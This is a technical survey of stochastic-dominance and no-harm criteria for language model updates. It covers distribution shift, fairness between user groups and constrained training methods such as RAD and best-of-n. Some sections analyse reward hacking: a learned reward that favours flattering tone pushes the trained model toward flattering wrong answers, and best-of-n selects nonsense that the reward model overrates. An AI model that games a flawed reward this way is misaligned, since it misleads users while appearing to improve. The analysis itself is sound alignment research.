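The proof for every possible mix covers only contexts on the developer's list. If users start writing in a language that the test data did not include, its share has grown by an infinite factor, so no α covers it. Pooled dominance with a margin can tolerate a small share of unseen contexts. In the running example, the new policy gives 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 than the reference. An unseen context in which the reference never fails and the new policy always does would cancel this advantage at a share of 5.7%. Jeong and Namkoong warn that their method offers meaningful protection only if the original study includes varied subpopulations. They note that fewer than 5% of participants in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. The section on training covers how RAD, which requires dominance on harm, performed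 on unfamiliar prompts.

Rewards can also change within a context. The same answer to the same tax question may be right this year and wrong the next. Duchi and colleagues assume in their main results that this does not happen, as do Jeong and Namkoong. Rewards within a context sometimes change because something the developer did not record has shifted. If group A's requests were half algebra and half geometry and became all geometry, A's gap at threshold 1 would go from −0.2 to +0.1, and the policy itself would seem to have become worse to a developer who recorded only the group.

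*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) tested such a change by training language models on a blend of two reward functions and scoring them on other blends. Models from two ordinary training methods did well on the original blend but lost reward steadily as the blend moved away from it, while robust versions lost less. Cai and colleagues showed that if the reward differs from what users value by at most ε for any answer, a measured gain of γ is a true gain of at least γ − 2ε. With ε = 0.03, a measured gain of 0.05 could therefore be a true loss of 0.01.

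Finally, the mix may change in response to the policy. The two policies then face different contexts, which makes a Simpson reversal possible. Cai and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the gain in average reward measured on the old agent's tasks differs from the gain after users have adapted by at most the total variation distance between the two task mixes. A gain of 0.05 therefore stays positive if the distance is below 0.05. The developer cannot measure that distance before release, because users have not yet responded to the new agent.

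A harmful update can look better after the users it harms leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models users who are more likely to leave when a system serves their group badly. In a simulation with three groups, repeatedly training for the best average on the remaining users produced a model that favoured one group. Training against the worst subpopulation, with α set to the smallest group's share, reduced this effect. In the running example, if half of group B left after the update, its share would fall from 10% to 5.3%. Comparing the two policies again on the remaining traffic would then show 7.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 instead of 6, although neither policy had improved.

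## Fairness between groups of users

Developers have a practical reason to require dominance in every group, since traffic may change. Fairness is a separate reason, and it would apply even if the mix of users never changed. In the running example, the wrong-answer rate in group B rises from 20% to 50%. Group A's gains outweigh this in the pooled comparison, but they don't help the people in B.

### The argument for protecting each group

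The argument has three premises:

1. Each group has a claim not to be worse off than it was under the reference policy.
2. Gains to other groups do not make up for a violation of this claim.
3. The developer can identify the groups that have such claims.

If all three are true, the developer should not release a policy that leaves an identifiable group worse off. Groupwise dominance follows if "worse off" covers the group's whole reward distribution. A higher average within the group would not be enough, because its members may weigh wrong answers differently. Dominance still concerns the group's distribution and not each member's outcome. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount.

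### Why the reference should count

The first premise gives last month's model a moral importance that it may not deserve. One defence of the premise is that users have built habits and software around the model, so a loss upsets their plans in a way that a missed gain does not. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, add that harm is always relative to something, so limiting it requires naming a reference policy.

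The reference policy may itself be unjust. Suppose a model answers speakers of a majority dialect wrongly 5% of the time and speakers of a minority dialect wrongly 45% of the time, because its developer collected little data on the minority dialect. An update changes these rates to 7% and 20%. The update fails groupwise dominance because the majority's error rate rises by 2 points, even though the minority's falls by 25. The requirement then preserves an advantage that the majority may never have been entitled to.

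The developer can limit the claim by setting a standard. For example, they could let a group's wrong-answer rate rise only if it stays at or below 10%. The update then passes. However, the developer now has to say what level of service each group is owed, a question that comparing with a reference avoided.

If the requirement always uses the latest release as its reference, the outcome also depends on the order of releases. Suppose the original model succeeds half the time in both groups. Update X would raise this to 90% in group A and leave B at 50%, while update Y would raise both groups to 75%. Either update dominates the original in both groups. But if the developer releases X first, Y can never follow, because A would drop from 90% to 75%. Keeping the original as the reference would allow Y, but A's users may by then rely on X.

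### Small groups and tolerances

The second premise gives every group a veto. Suppose a new policy would give a group with 0.1% of traffic 1 more wrong answer per 100 requests, and everyone else 5 fewer. Out of a million requests, the small group would get 10 more wrong answers and the others 49,950 fewer. To prefer the reference, an evaluator who cares only about wrong answers would have to consider a wrong answer in the small group about 5,000 times as bad as one elsewhere. In the running example a factor of three was enough, so the veto was much easier to defend there.

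If the developer can identify members of the small group, it can keep the reference policy for them and give everyone else the new one. Nobody is worse off, and the only remaining drawback of the veto is having to run two models.

A second reply is to allow a tolerance, so that the gap D_c(t) may be as high as, say, 0.02 in any group. The update above then passes, while the running example still fails because B's gap is 0.30. Scauda and colleagues support tolerances in principle. They maximise the average outcome subject to a chosen limit on harm, because they think it is often unrealistic to demand that a policy for a whole population cause no harm.

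Their limit applies to harm in the population as a whole, so it allows all the harm to fall on one group. An allowance of 3 extra wrong answers per 100 requests would cover the entire loss in group B, which is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 of all requests. A developer who wants to keep a weakened form of the first premise therefore needs a separate tolerance for each group.

Tolerances also accumulate. If a group may lose 2 points with each release, it can lose 20 over ten releases. Comparing each release with a fixed early version as well as the previous one prevents this.

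### Drawing the groups

The third premise leaves open which groups count, and the answer can decide the result. Suppose the reference succeeds 70% of the time for everyone and the users fall into four equally large categories. The new policy has these success rates:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| Older users | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| All ages | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

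The new policy dominates the reference among women, men, younger users and older users, but it is 10 points worse for younger women and older men, who make up half of all users. A developer who reports results by gender and by age separately would not find this harm.

Someone who opposes an update can also choose groups that make it look worse. Almost every update worsens the responses to some prompts, so a critic can collect those prompts afterwards and call the people who sent them a group. Fixing the list of groups in advance, as recommended in the section on data needs, prevents both practices if the developer also has a reason for each group, such as a shared language or a legal protection against discrimination.

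The groups on the list may overlap, and the requirement applies to each of them, so a younger woman belongs to at least two protected groups. As the table shows, a policy can pass for women and for younger users but fail for younger women, so the list has to include the combinations that matter. Each combination needs its own data. For groups that the developer cannot name, the α-subpopulations of the previous section offer partial protection.

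The developer needs group labels only for the evaluation data to test an update, but has to recognise a group's members in deployment to keep using the reference policy for them. Choosing a model by a user's race or gender could itself be unfair.

### Gains that widen a gap

Dominance over a reference policy doesn't guarantee equal results across groups. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on past records and compared the results between groups. In one task, which used census data, the policy predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. In another, it chose when to remind patients to collect a prescription, with a reward of 1 if they collected it.

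| Task | First group, before and after | Second group, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, highest average reward | 0.498 → 0.902 | 0.501 → 0.737 | 0.003 → 0.165 |
| Reminders (women, men), highest average reward | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.07 |
| Reminders (women, men), with a limit on the gap | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

The two income groups are probably men and women, though one of the paper's tables labels them by race. Because the rewards are 0 or 1, a higher average is equivalent to first-order dominance. All three policies in the table therefore satisfy groupwise dominance over the policy that produced the records, even though the income gap grew more than fiftyfold. The original gap was small only because that policy guessed at random and so did equally badly for everyone.

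In the reminder task, limiting the gap lowers the result for women by one point and raises it for men by two. Groupwise dominance does not determine which of the two reminder policies is better, since neither leaves either group below its starting point.

Equality doesn't guarantee freedom from harm either. Guo and colleagues compared their own method with an older algorithm, RobinHood, which pursues reward only when it is confident that the gap between groups is below a set limit. In a task with four possible answers and groups defined by education, with a limit of 0.03, RobinHood reached a gap of 0.024 but an average reward of only 0.137. Both groups were worse off than under random guessing, which earned about 0.25 in each. Guo and colleagues' method earned 0.521 with a gap of 0.033, and RobinHood itself earned 0.501 under a looser limit of 0.05. The failure may therefore be due more to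 applying a strict limit to small samples than to pursuing equality. It still shows that a developer who wants both equality and no harm has to require both.

Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't affect whether the policy dominates the reference within that group, but it changes the gap in average reward between groups. Learned rewards usually leave such constants undetermined, so that gap may mean very little.

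### Putting the worst-off group first

An early proposal for protecting groups in language model research was to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made this proposal in *MaxMin-RLHF*, objecting to training on a single reward function, which averages the preferences of everyone who gave feedback. In their test on film reviews, a majority of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on the single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

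Chakraborty and colleagues proved what they call an impossibility result: such a model must fall short of the best model for a group, by an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. The result concerns the distance from each group's own best model, so a group can fall far short of that model and still be better off than under the reference. Their remedy was to estimate several reward functions from the comparisons and train the model to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

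Maximising the lowest reward does not protect a group that already does well. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, a model could improve its worst group while doubling failures in another. The method also compares reward levels across groups, which is questionable for the reasons above. Other researchers therefore compare each group's reward with the highest reward that any available model could give it. The shortfall is the group's regret, and the developer minimises the largest regret.

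This can leave a group worse off than the baseline. Suppose a model predicts income from age with one slope for both groups. The best slope is 1 for group A and 4 for group B. The baseline ignores age, so its slope is 0. A group's avoidable error is the squared difference between the model's slope and the group's best slope.

| Slope | Error in A | Error in B | Share of possible improvement, A | Share of possible improvement, B |
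|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 (smallest worst regret) | 2.25 | 2.25 | −125% | 86% |
| 1.6 (largest worst improvement) | 0.36 | 5.76 | 64% | 64% |

At a slope of 2.5 the two regrets are equal, so no other slope has a lower worst regret. But A's error is more than double its baseline value of 1. Age could not have helped much in A, so A had little to gain, and the method treats A's loss as small compared with what B could lose.

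### Relative improvement and its no-harm theorem

The last two columns of the table show a measure that Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose to use instead of regret. For group g and model f it is

ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f_g*)),

where R_g is the average loss in the group, f₀ is the baseline and f_g* is the best available model for that group alone. The developer picks the model with the highest value of ρ in its worst group. If someone multiplies all of a group's losses by ten or adds a constant to them, ρ doesn't change, so the groups need not share a scale. The rule comes from bargaining theory, where it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to a negotiation in which the parties fall back on the baseline if they cannot agree.

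In census data for North Dakota, age could improve income predictions about ten times more for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimising the worst regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. Maximising the worst relative improvement gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. Across 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping, Han and colleagues found that the two groups' possible improvements differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of cases.

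Their no-harm theorem states that the chosen model leaves no group with a higher average loss than the baseline does. The baseline's own ρ is 0 in every group, so if the developer can choose the baseline, the best achievable worst-group value of ρ is at least 0. The chosen model therefore has ρ of at least 0 in every group, which means no group's average loss has risen.

The condition that the baseline is available holds for a developer who fine-tunes the reference model, because training starts from the reference itself. A developer who trains a smaller model to replace it usually cannot reproduce the reference exactly, so some groups may end up below it. Han and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if at least one available model beats the baseline in every group. The theorem describes the exact optimum, which a model trained on a sample can miss. Han and colleagues' error bound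 gets worse as the smallest room for improvement in any group approaches zero.

Han and colleagues' experiments use a baseline that predicts the same income for everyone, so a guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is weak protection. A developer updating a chatbot would want the current model as f₀, but Han and colleagues consider a model that already embodies a compromise between groups "generally unsuitable" as a baseline. The difference between its loss and the best possible loss no longer measures how much there is to learn about a group, and a group that is happy with the old compromise has no reason to negotiate. The proof still works with such a baseline as long as every group has some room to improve, but the percentages no longer have a clear interpretation.

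If no available model improves on the old compromise for one group without hurting another, the method can only return a model that leaves each group's loss unchanged. Groupwise dominance would also rule out any other model.

Protecting every group also raises the average error less than reducing each group's error by the same proportion. In the slope example, with equally large groups, the average error is 2.25 at a slope of 2.5 and 3.06 at 1.6. A developer who wants only to avoid harm could choose a slope of 2, which leaves A's error at its baseline value of 1 and gives B an error of 4, for an average of 2.5.

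The theorem does not establish dominance for rewards with more than two values, because it is about average loss. Han and colleagues note that their criterion works for any list of objectives, which suggests that the developer can treat each pair of a group and a threshold as a separate objective, with the probability of scoring at or below the threshold as its loss. If the worst ρ over all pairs is at least 0, the new policy is no more likely than the reference to score at or below any threshold in any group, which is groupwise dominance. The denominator of ρ is zero for pairs in which the reference already does as well as possible, so the developer has to handle those pairs as plain constraints.

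### A guarantee for overlapping groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study language models when the only feedback is comparisons. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, they learn a policy that can answer differently depending on the groups a user belongs to. They measure each group's result by its distortion, which is the average utility the group would get from its own best lottery (a fixed set of probabilities for the responses) divided by the average utility it gets from the learned policy. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group's best lottery would give it 25% more average utility than the learned policy does.

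Overlapping groups make this difficult, because a younger woman belongs to two groups but receives one answer. Training a separate policy for each combination of K groups would take up to 2^K policies. The method of Brodkey and colleagues keeps one lottery per group, combines the lotteries of a user's groups when it serves that user, and updates them from the user's single comparison. The number of users it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share.

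With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. Utilities run from 0 to 1. At β = 2, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 88% of the time, and the limit is 1.31. At β = 4 the figures are 98% and 2.07. The guarantee gets weaker as choices become more reliable because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly a user cares. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case, although groups whose members share a favourite response can come close to 1. On ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 on average, against 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

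Brodkey and colleagues use each group's best lottery as the benchmark, so their result does not guarantee that no group is harmed, but it does limit the harm. They require the learned policy to stay close to a reference lottery, and the reference itself is always one of the permitted lotteries. The learned policy's average utility in each group is therefore at least 1/1.31, or 76%, of the reference's when β = 2. For the same reason, the reference cannot win noticeably more than half of its comparisons with the learned policy in any group. A group's average utility can still fall, because most members may slightly prefer the new answers while a few lose a lot. A test on the whole reward distribution would detect such losses, but comparisons alone do not provide enough information for one.

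### Ranking groups by need

Atkinson and Bourguignon's sequential dominance replaces the second premise with a weaker one, under which a loss can be offset by gains to a needier group but not by gains to a less needy group.

As before, number the groups from the neediest, 1, to the least needy, n. Let v_j be the value that an evaluator puts on moving a member of group j up by one reward level from a given threshold t. The evaluator prefers more reward to less and gives priority to need, so v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … ≥ v_n ≥ 0. From the utility formula in the section on pooled and conditional dominance, the evaluator's loss from the new policy at that threshold is v_1 w_1 D_1 + … + v_n w_n D_n. With two groups, we can rewrite this as

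v_1 w_1 D_1 + v_2 w_2 D_2 = (v_1 − v_2) K_1 + v_2 K_2,

where K_1 = w_1 D_1 and K_2 = w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2. For n groups, the same step gives

(v_1 − v_2) K_1 + … + (v_{n−1} − v_n) K_{n−1} + v_n K_n,

where K_k is the earlier running total of weighted gaps over the k neediest groups. None of the multipliers is negative. If K_k(t) is at most 0 for every k and every t, no such evaluator loses from the new policy.

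The condition is also necessary. If K_k is positive at some threshold, then an evaluator who puts a value of 1 on crossing that threshold in the k neediest groups, and no value on anything else, respects the ranking but prefers the reference.

The new policy in the running example passes if A is the needier group and fails if B is, because A's gain cannot offset a loss in a needier group.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and beginners, intermediate users and experts, from most to least needy, make up 20%, 30% and 50% of traffic. An update lowers the wrong-answer rate by 10 points for beginners and 4 points for experts but raises it by 5 points for intermediate users. Weighting each change by traffic share and adding the groups in order of need gives running totals of −0.020, −0.005 and −0.025. None is positive, so the update passes. The beginners' gain offsets the intermediate users' loss. If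 the intermediate users' rate rises by 8 points instead, the totals are −0.020, +0.004 and −0.016. The update now fails, although the pooled total is still negative, because the experts' gain cannot offset a loss by needier users.

A developer may be unable to rank some pairs of groups by need, for example beginners and speakers of a minority dialect. The condition then applies to sets of groups. A set qualifies if the developer ranks no group outside it as needier than a group in it, and the weighted gaps in every qualifying set must add up to at most 0 at every threshold. If the developer ranks all the groups, the qualifying sets are the neediest group, the neediest two and so on, which gives sequential dominance. If the developer ranks none, each group qualifies by itself, and the condition becomes groupwise dominance.

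## Training a policy under each requirement

In an ideal case, ordinary training already gives dominance on every prompt, so the developer needs no extra constraint to protect the contexts they have chosen. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways.

### Exact optimisation dominates on every prompt

As an earlier section explained, exact RLHF multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and response y to prompt x then gets the probability

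π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The dominance that Gans proved for every prompt follows from comparing the two cumulative curves at a threshold t. The ratio F_new(t | x)/F_ref(t | x) equals the average factor e^(r/λ) over the reference responses that score at most t, divided by the average factor over all reference responses. The responses that score at most t have the smallest factors, so the ratio is at most 1.

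The proof works for any factor that never decreases as the reward rises. Reducing λ multiplies the probabilities by another factor that increases with the reward, so a policy trained with a smaller λ dominates one trained with a larger λ.

Best-of-n selection gets the same result without training. The system draws n independent responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. That reward is at most t only if all n rewards are, so

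F_new(t | x) = F_ref(t | x)^n,

which is never above F_ref(t | x). The coding assistant from the first section gives a wrong answer 20% of the time and scores at most 1 in 70% of cases. With n = 4, these figures fall to 0.16% and 24%, at the price of generating four responses for each request.

### Errors in the reward model

Both results hold for the reward the developer optimises, which may differ from true quality. Gans models the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality and s is a spurious feature that raters happened to favour.

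Suppose s is 1 if a response has a flattering tone and 0 if it doesn't, and α = 0.4. With λ = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(2q + 3s). The reference answers correctly (q = 1) 80% of the time on every prompt. On 90% of prompts, no answer flatters the user. On the other 10%, all the wrong answers flatter the user and none of the correct ones do.

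| Share of wrong answers | Reference | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 20% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Prompts where wrong answers flatter | 20% | 40.5% | 64.9% |
| All prompts | 20% | 7.0% | 6.9% |

The trained policy dominates the reference on every prompt in learned reward. In true quality, it dominates when the prompts are pooled but fails to dominate on a tenth of them individually. Halving λ hardly changes the pooled error rate but makes the failure on those prompts much worse.

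Best-of-n has the same weakness. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses to a prompt are nonsense that the reward model ranks above everything else. The reward model then misranks only about 2% of random pairs of responses, but best-of-4 returns nonsense 3.9% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of n, however bad the reward model is, so a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses can occur in at most 4 in 10,000 under best-of-4.

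*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate if the reward model rarely ranks a pair of responses incorrectly. The win rate is the probability that a new response beats a reference response, with ties counting half. Large n can still cause reward hacking, so the paper adds a penalty on policies that make some responses far more likely than the reference does, and proves that with this penalty performance doesn't decay as n grows. But a high win rate doesn't establish dominance. Candidate Y from the first section wins 58.5% of comparisons with the reference, yet gives more wrong answers than the reference does.

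### Shared parameters and few samples

The exact solution adjusts each prompt's probabilities separately, which a network with shared parameters may be unable to do. Suppose a model cannot tell experts, who are 90% of its users, from beginners. The reward is 1 when an expert gets a technical answer or a beginner gets a plain one, and 0 otherwise. The reference policy writes technical answers half the time. A technical answer has an expected reward of 0.9 and a plain one 0.1, so with λ = 0.5 the best policy writes technical answers 83% of the time.

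The success rate rises from 50% to 83% for experts and falls from 50% to 17% for beginners. The pooled rate rises to 77%, so the new policy satisfies pooled dominance. Only the reference satisfies groupwise dominance here, because giving more technical answers hurts beginners and giving fewer hurts experts.

Training also uses few responses to each prompt, which makes Z(x) hard to estimate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with λ = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 responses to a single prompt, because Z(x) is an average that depends almost entirely on responses with rewards some ten standard deviations above the mean. Direct preference optimisation cancels Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt. But the rejected response may be better than what the model usually writes,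 and training can then lower the probability of a response that would have improved the model.

### RAD, a pooled constraint on harm

A developer can respond to these problems by adding dominance as an explicit constraint, as Chittepu and colleagues' method, RAD, does for harm. RAD uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, both trained on human comparisons. The reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning. RAD maximises helpfulness with the usual KL penalty, subject to a condition on costs, by repeating the following steps.

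1. Draw two responses to each prompt in the batch from the current policy, and score them with both models.
2. Put all the costs into one list, whatever prompt they came from, and read off the cost quantiles at a fixed set of levels. These values, which the paper calls particles, stand for the policy's cost distribution. The reference gets a list of its own.
3. Compute the surrogate S, the average amount by which the reference's quantile exceeds the new policy's, counting only the levels where it does:

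   S = ∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq, for q from 0 to 1.

4. Update the policy so that responses with higher training scores become more likely. The training score is the helpfulness reward after the KL penalty, plus a multiplier μ times a bonus for low cost.
5. Raise μ if S is below a target κ, and lower it if S is above κ. This is dual ascent.

The surrogate also solves an optimal transport problem, a formulation that RAD adapts from Melnyk and colleagues. The problem is to move the new policy's costs onto the reference's with the smallest total increase, ignoring any decreases. The exact solution has sudden jumps, so Chittepu and colleagues add an entropy term to smooth it. They solve the smoothed problem with Sinkhorn iterations, which alternately rescale the rows and columns of a matrix until both have the right totals.

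The bonus in step 4 comes from the chain rule. Let a_i be the amount by which S would grow if the i-th quantile fell by one unit. A response with cost c receives a bonus equal to the sum of a_i over all quantiles that are at least c, so the sum includes more terms when c is lower. The exact derivative of a quantile includes the probability density at that point. This density is unknown, so the estimator leaves it out, which changes the size of each term but not its sign.

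### Meeting the constraint without dominating

The condition S ≥ κ rewards lower cost quantiles but doesn't penalise higher ones. Dominance requires the average amount by which the new policy's quantile exceeds the reference's to be zero. The table compares four new policies with a reference whose cost is always 0, using κ = 10.

| New policy's costs | S | Average excess over the reference | Mean cost | Meets S ≥ 10? | Dominates? |
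|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 always | 10 | 0 | −10 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 always | 5 | 0 | −5 | No | Yes |
| −20 (90%) or +50 (10%) | 18 | 5 | −13 | Yes | No |
| −20 (60%) or +50 (40%) | 12 | 20 | +8 | Yes | No |

The last policy has a higher mean cost than the reference, so even the expected-cost limit that RAD replaces would have rejected it.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a corollary, where they show that the mean cost falls by at least κ minus the average excess. The full reduction of κ is therefore guaranteed only if the excess is zero. They write that in practice the excess typically approaches zero near convergence. Readers cannot check this from the results, because the paper reports only S minus the excess, which equals the difference in mean cost.

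The gradient also does little to reduce the worst costs. Apart from the smoothing, a_i is zero at any level where the new policy's quantile is above the reference's. If this holds at the highest quantiles, a response with a cost of 50 and one with a cost of 500 both get no bonus.

RAD can weight the quantiles unequally, for example by counting only the worst tenth of costs. The third policy then fails, because its worst tenth is worse than the reference's. But within the worst tenth, a fall in fairly high costs can still offset a rise in the very highest.

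A developer who wants pooled dominance should instead limit how far the new policy's cumulative curve rises above the old one's, since a lower curve means higher rewards. Cen and colleagues measure this excess as the largest amount by which the new curve lies above the old one within a chosen range, with each curve pooling all the data. Their method searches for a model whose curve is lower by at least ε throughout the range, then repeats the search from that model. If the first model is the reference, every accepted model dominates it over that range. With first-order dominance there can be at most 1/ε such steps, because the curve starts at or below 1 and cannot fall below 0.

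### RAD's results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under seven weightings of the quantiles, with three random seeds each. They compared it with Safe RLHF, which limits expected cost. On test prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the cost model classified 55% of the reference's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds.

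| Weighting in RAD | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Wins against Safe RLHF, HarmBench | Losses against Safe RLHF, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| Near the 90th percentile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| Worst tenth | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
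| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

The last four weightings give more weight to higher costs, using different formulas. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD produces more safe responses than both baselines, but two of the seven weightings produced fewer than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails. On HarmBench, only the power weighting, and perhaps the exponential one, has a lead clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The worst-tenth weighting gave the most safe responses, but its average cost on BeaverTails was more than four standard deviations higher than Safe RLHF's, and it won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

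All seven versions beat the reference on HarmBench, winning on 67% to 77% of the prompts. The reference's response was less harmful on 11% to 25% of them, though a single pair of responses is weak evidence of whether the new policy is worse on a prompt. Chittepu and colleagues don't report results by type of harm or by user group, so RAD could have become worse at handling one kind of request without these figures showing it. RAD's costs also come from a model trained on comparisons, which may not determine the level of the costs on each prompt.

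### Multipliers as utility functions

The difference between the two requirements in training is easiest to see from their multipliers. To enforce pooled dominance, a developer attaches a multiplier μ_t ≥ 0 to each threshold t and subtracts the weighted gaps from the training objective J:

J(π) − Σ_t μ_t [F_π(t) − F_ref(t)].

F_π(t) is the average, over the policy's responses, of an indicator that is 1 when the reward is at most t and 0 otherwise. We can therefore rewrite the expression as

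J(π) + E_π[u(r)] − E_ref[u(r)], where u(r) = −Σ_{t ≥ r} μ_t.

With scores 0, 1 and 2, the utilities are u(0) = −μ_0 − μ_1, u(1) = −μ_1 and u(2) = 0. They never decrease as the score rises, so the constraint works like an extra reward from an evaluator who prefers higher scores. Training looks for the policy that does best under the utility least favorable to it. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński established this result in 2003 and 2004, and Dai and colleagues restate it. For second-order dominance, u is also concave. RAD's bonus has the same form, since it never rises with cost and is the same function on every prompt.

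Conditional dominance needs a multiplier μ_{c,t} for every threshold in every context. The same steps give a utility that depends on the context:

u(c, r) = −(1/w_c) Σ_{t ≥ r} μ_{c,t}.

These are the two families of evaluators from the comparison of pooled and conditional dominance, now acting as extra rewards during training.

If the developer maximises the same reward that the constraint protects and can find the exact solution, all the multipliers are zero, because the solution already dominates the reference on every prompt. The constraint matters when the developer maximises a different reward. Suppose a response is either safe or unsafe, the reference gives safe responses 80% of the time, and group A makes up 90% of traffic. A safe response is 1 point more helpful than an unsafe one in group A, and 1 point less helpful in group B, whose users ask for dangerous details. The developer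 maximises helpfulness with λ = 0.5.

| | Safe in A | Safe in B | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No constraint | 97% | 35% | 91% |
| Pooled dominance in safety | 97% | 35% | 91% |
| Groupwise dominance in safety | 97% | 80% | 95% |

The unconstrained policy already satisfies the pooled constraint, so the constraint's multiplier is zero and it doesn't change the policy. The groupwise constraint adds a 1-point bonus for safe responses in B, which exactly cancels their disadvantage in helpfulness, and no bonus in A.

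If the groups are equally large, the pooled constraint does have an effect, because the unconstrained policy is then safe only 66% of the time. The constraint adds a bonus of about 0.53 points in both groups, which raises the pooled rate of safe responses to 80%. The rate is 99% in A, where users already got safe responses, and 61% in B.

### A multiplier for every context

When dominance is required in each context, the number of multipliers grows with the number of contexts. A score from 0 to 10 has ten thresholds that matter, so pooled dominance needs ten multipliers, dominance in each of 100 groups needs 1,000, and dominance on each of a million prompts needs ten million. The developer must also estimate the gaps in each context from responses in that context.

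Small samples can produce large gaps by chance. If a group's new and old policies have the same continuous reward distribution and the developer draws ten responses from each, the largest observed gap is at least 0.2 about 68% of the time. This noise would change the multipliers just as a real regression would. With 1,000 responses from each policy, a gap of that size would almost never appear. Random batches make the problem worse, since a batch of 1,000 prompts contains on average one from a group with 0.1% of traffic. The developer therefore needs stratified sampling in training as well as in testing, and has to reweight the main objective to correct for it.

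Dai and colleagues reduce the computation that a dominance constraint requires. The standard exact formulation adds a number of variables that grows with the square of the sample size, on the order of 100 million for 10,000 responses. At each step, their solver draws a batch, finds the thresholds at which the new policy has too many low outcomes, and uses smoothed step functions at those thresholds as the utility. Their formulation also allows several constraints, each with its own reference distribution, as groupwise dominance requires. They tested the solver on problems in areas such as finance and supply chains.

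A developer could adapt RAD in a similar way by sorting costs within each group, limiting the excess instead of rewarding S, and keeping one multiplier per group. For single prompts, a second network could predict u(x, r) from the prompt, so that similar prompts share evidence. That network would detect only regressions that follow a pattern it can learn, so it would probably miss a loss confined to a few unusual prompts.

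RAD and the methods of Cen and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues constrain pooled outcomes in their published experiments. None of them enforces conditional dominance for a language model, though other methods may.

### Rewards as quantiles of the reference's answers

Another approach changes the reward so that it means the same thing on every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues replace a response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that matches or beats 90% of them gets 0.9, whether the prompt is easy or hard. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the quantiles.

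If no two rewards are equal, the reference's quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Z(x) then has the same known value everywhere, λ(e^(1/λ) − 1), and training becomes a regression. For each response, the network adjusts the log ratio of its new probability to its reference probability towards a target computed from the quantile. Under the exact solution, the probability of a quantile reward of at most t is

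(e^(t/λ) − 1)/(e^(1/λ) − 1).

This curve is convex and runs from 0 to 1, so it lies on or below the reference's straight line. The policy therefore dominates the reference on every prompt. At λ = 0.1, 0.7% of its responses would fall in the worse half of the reference's range.

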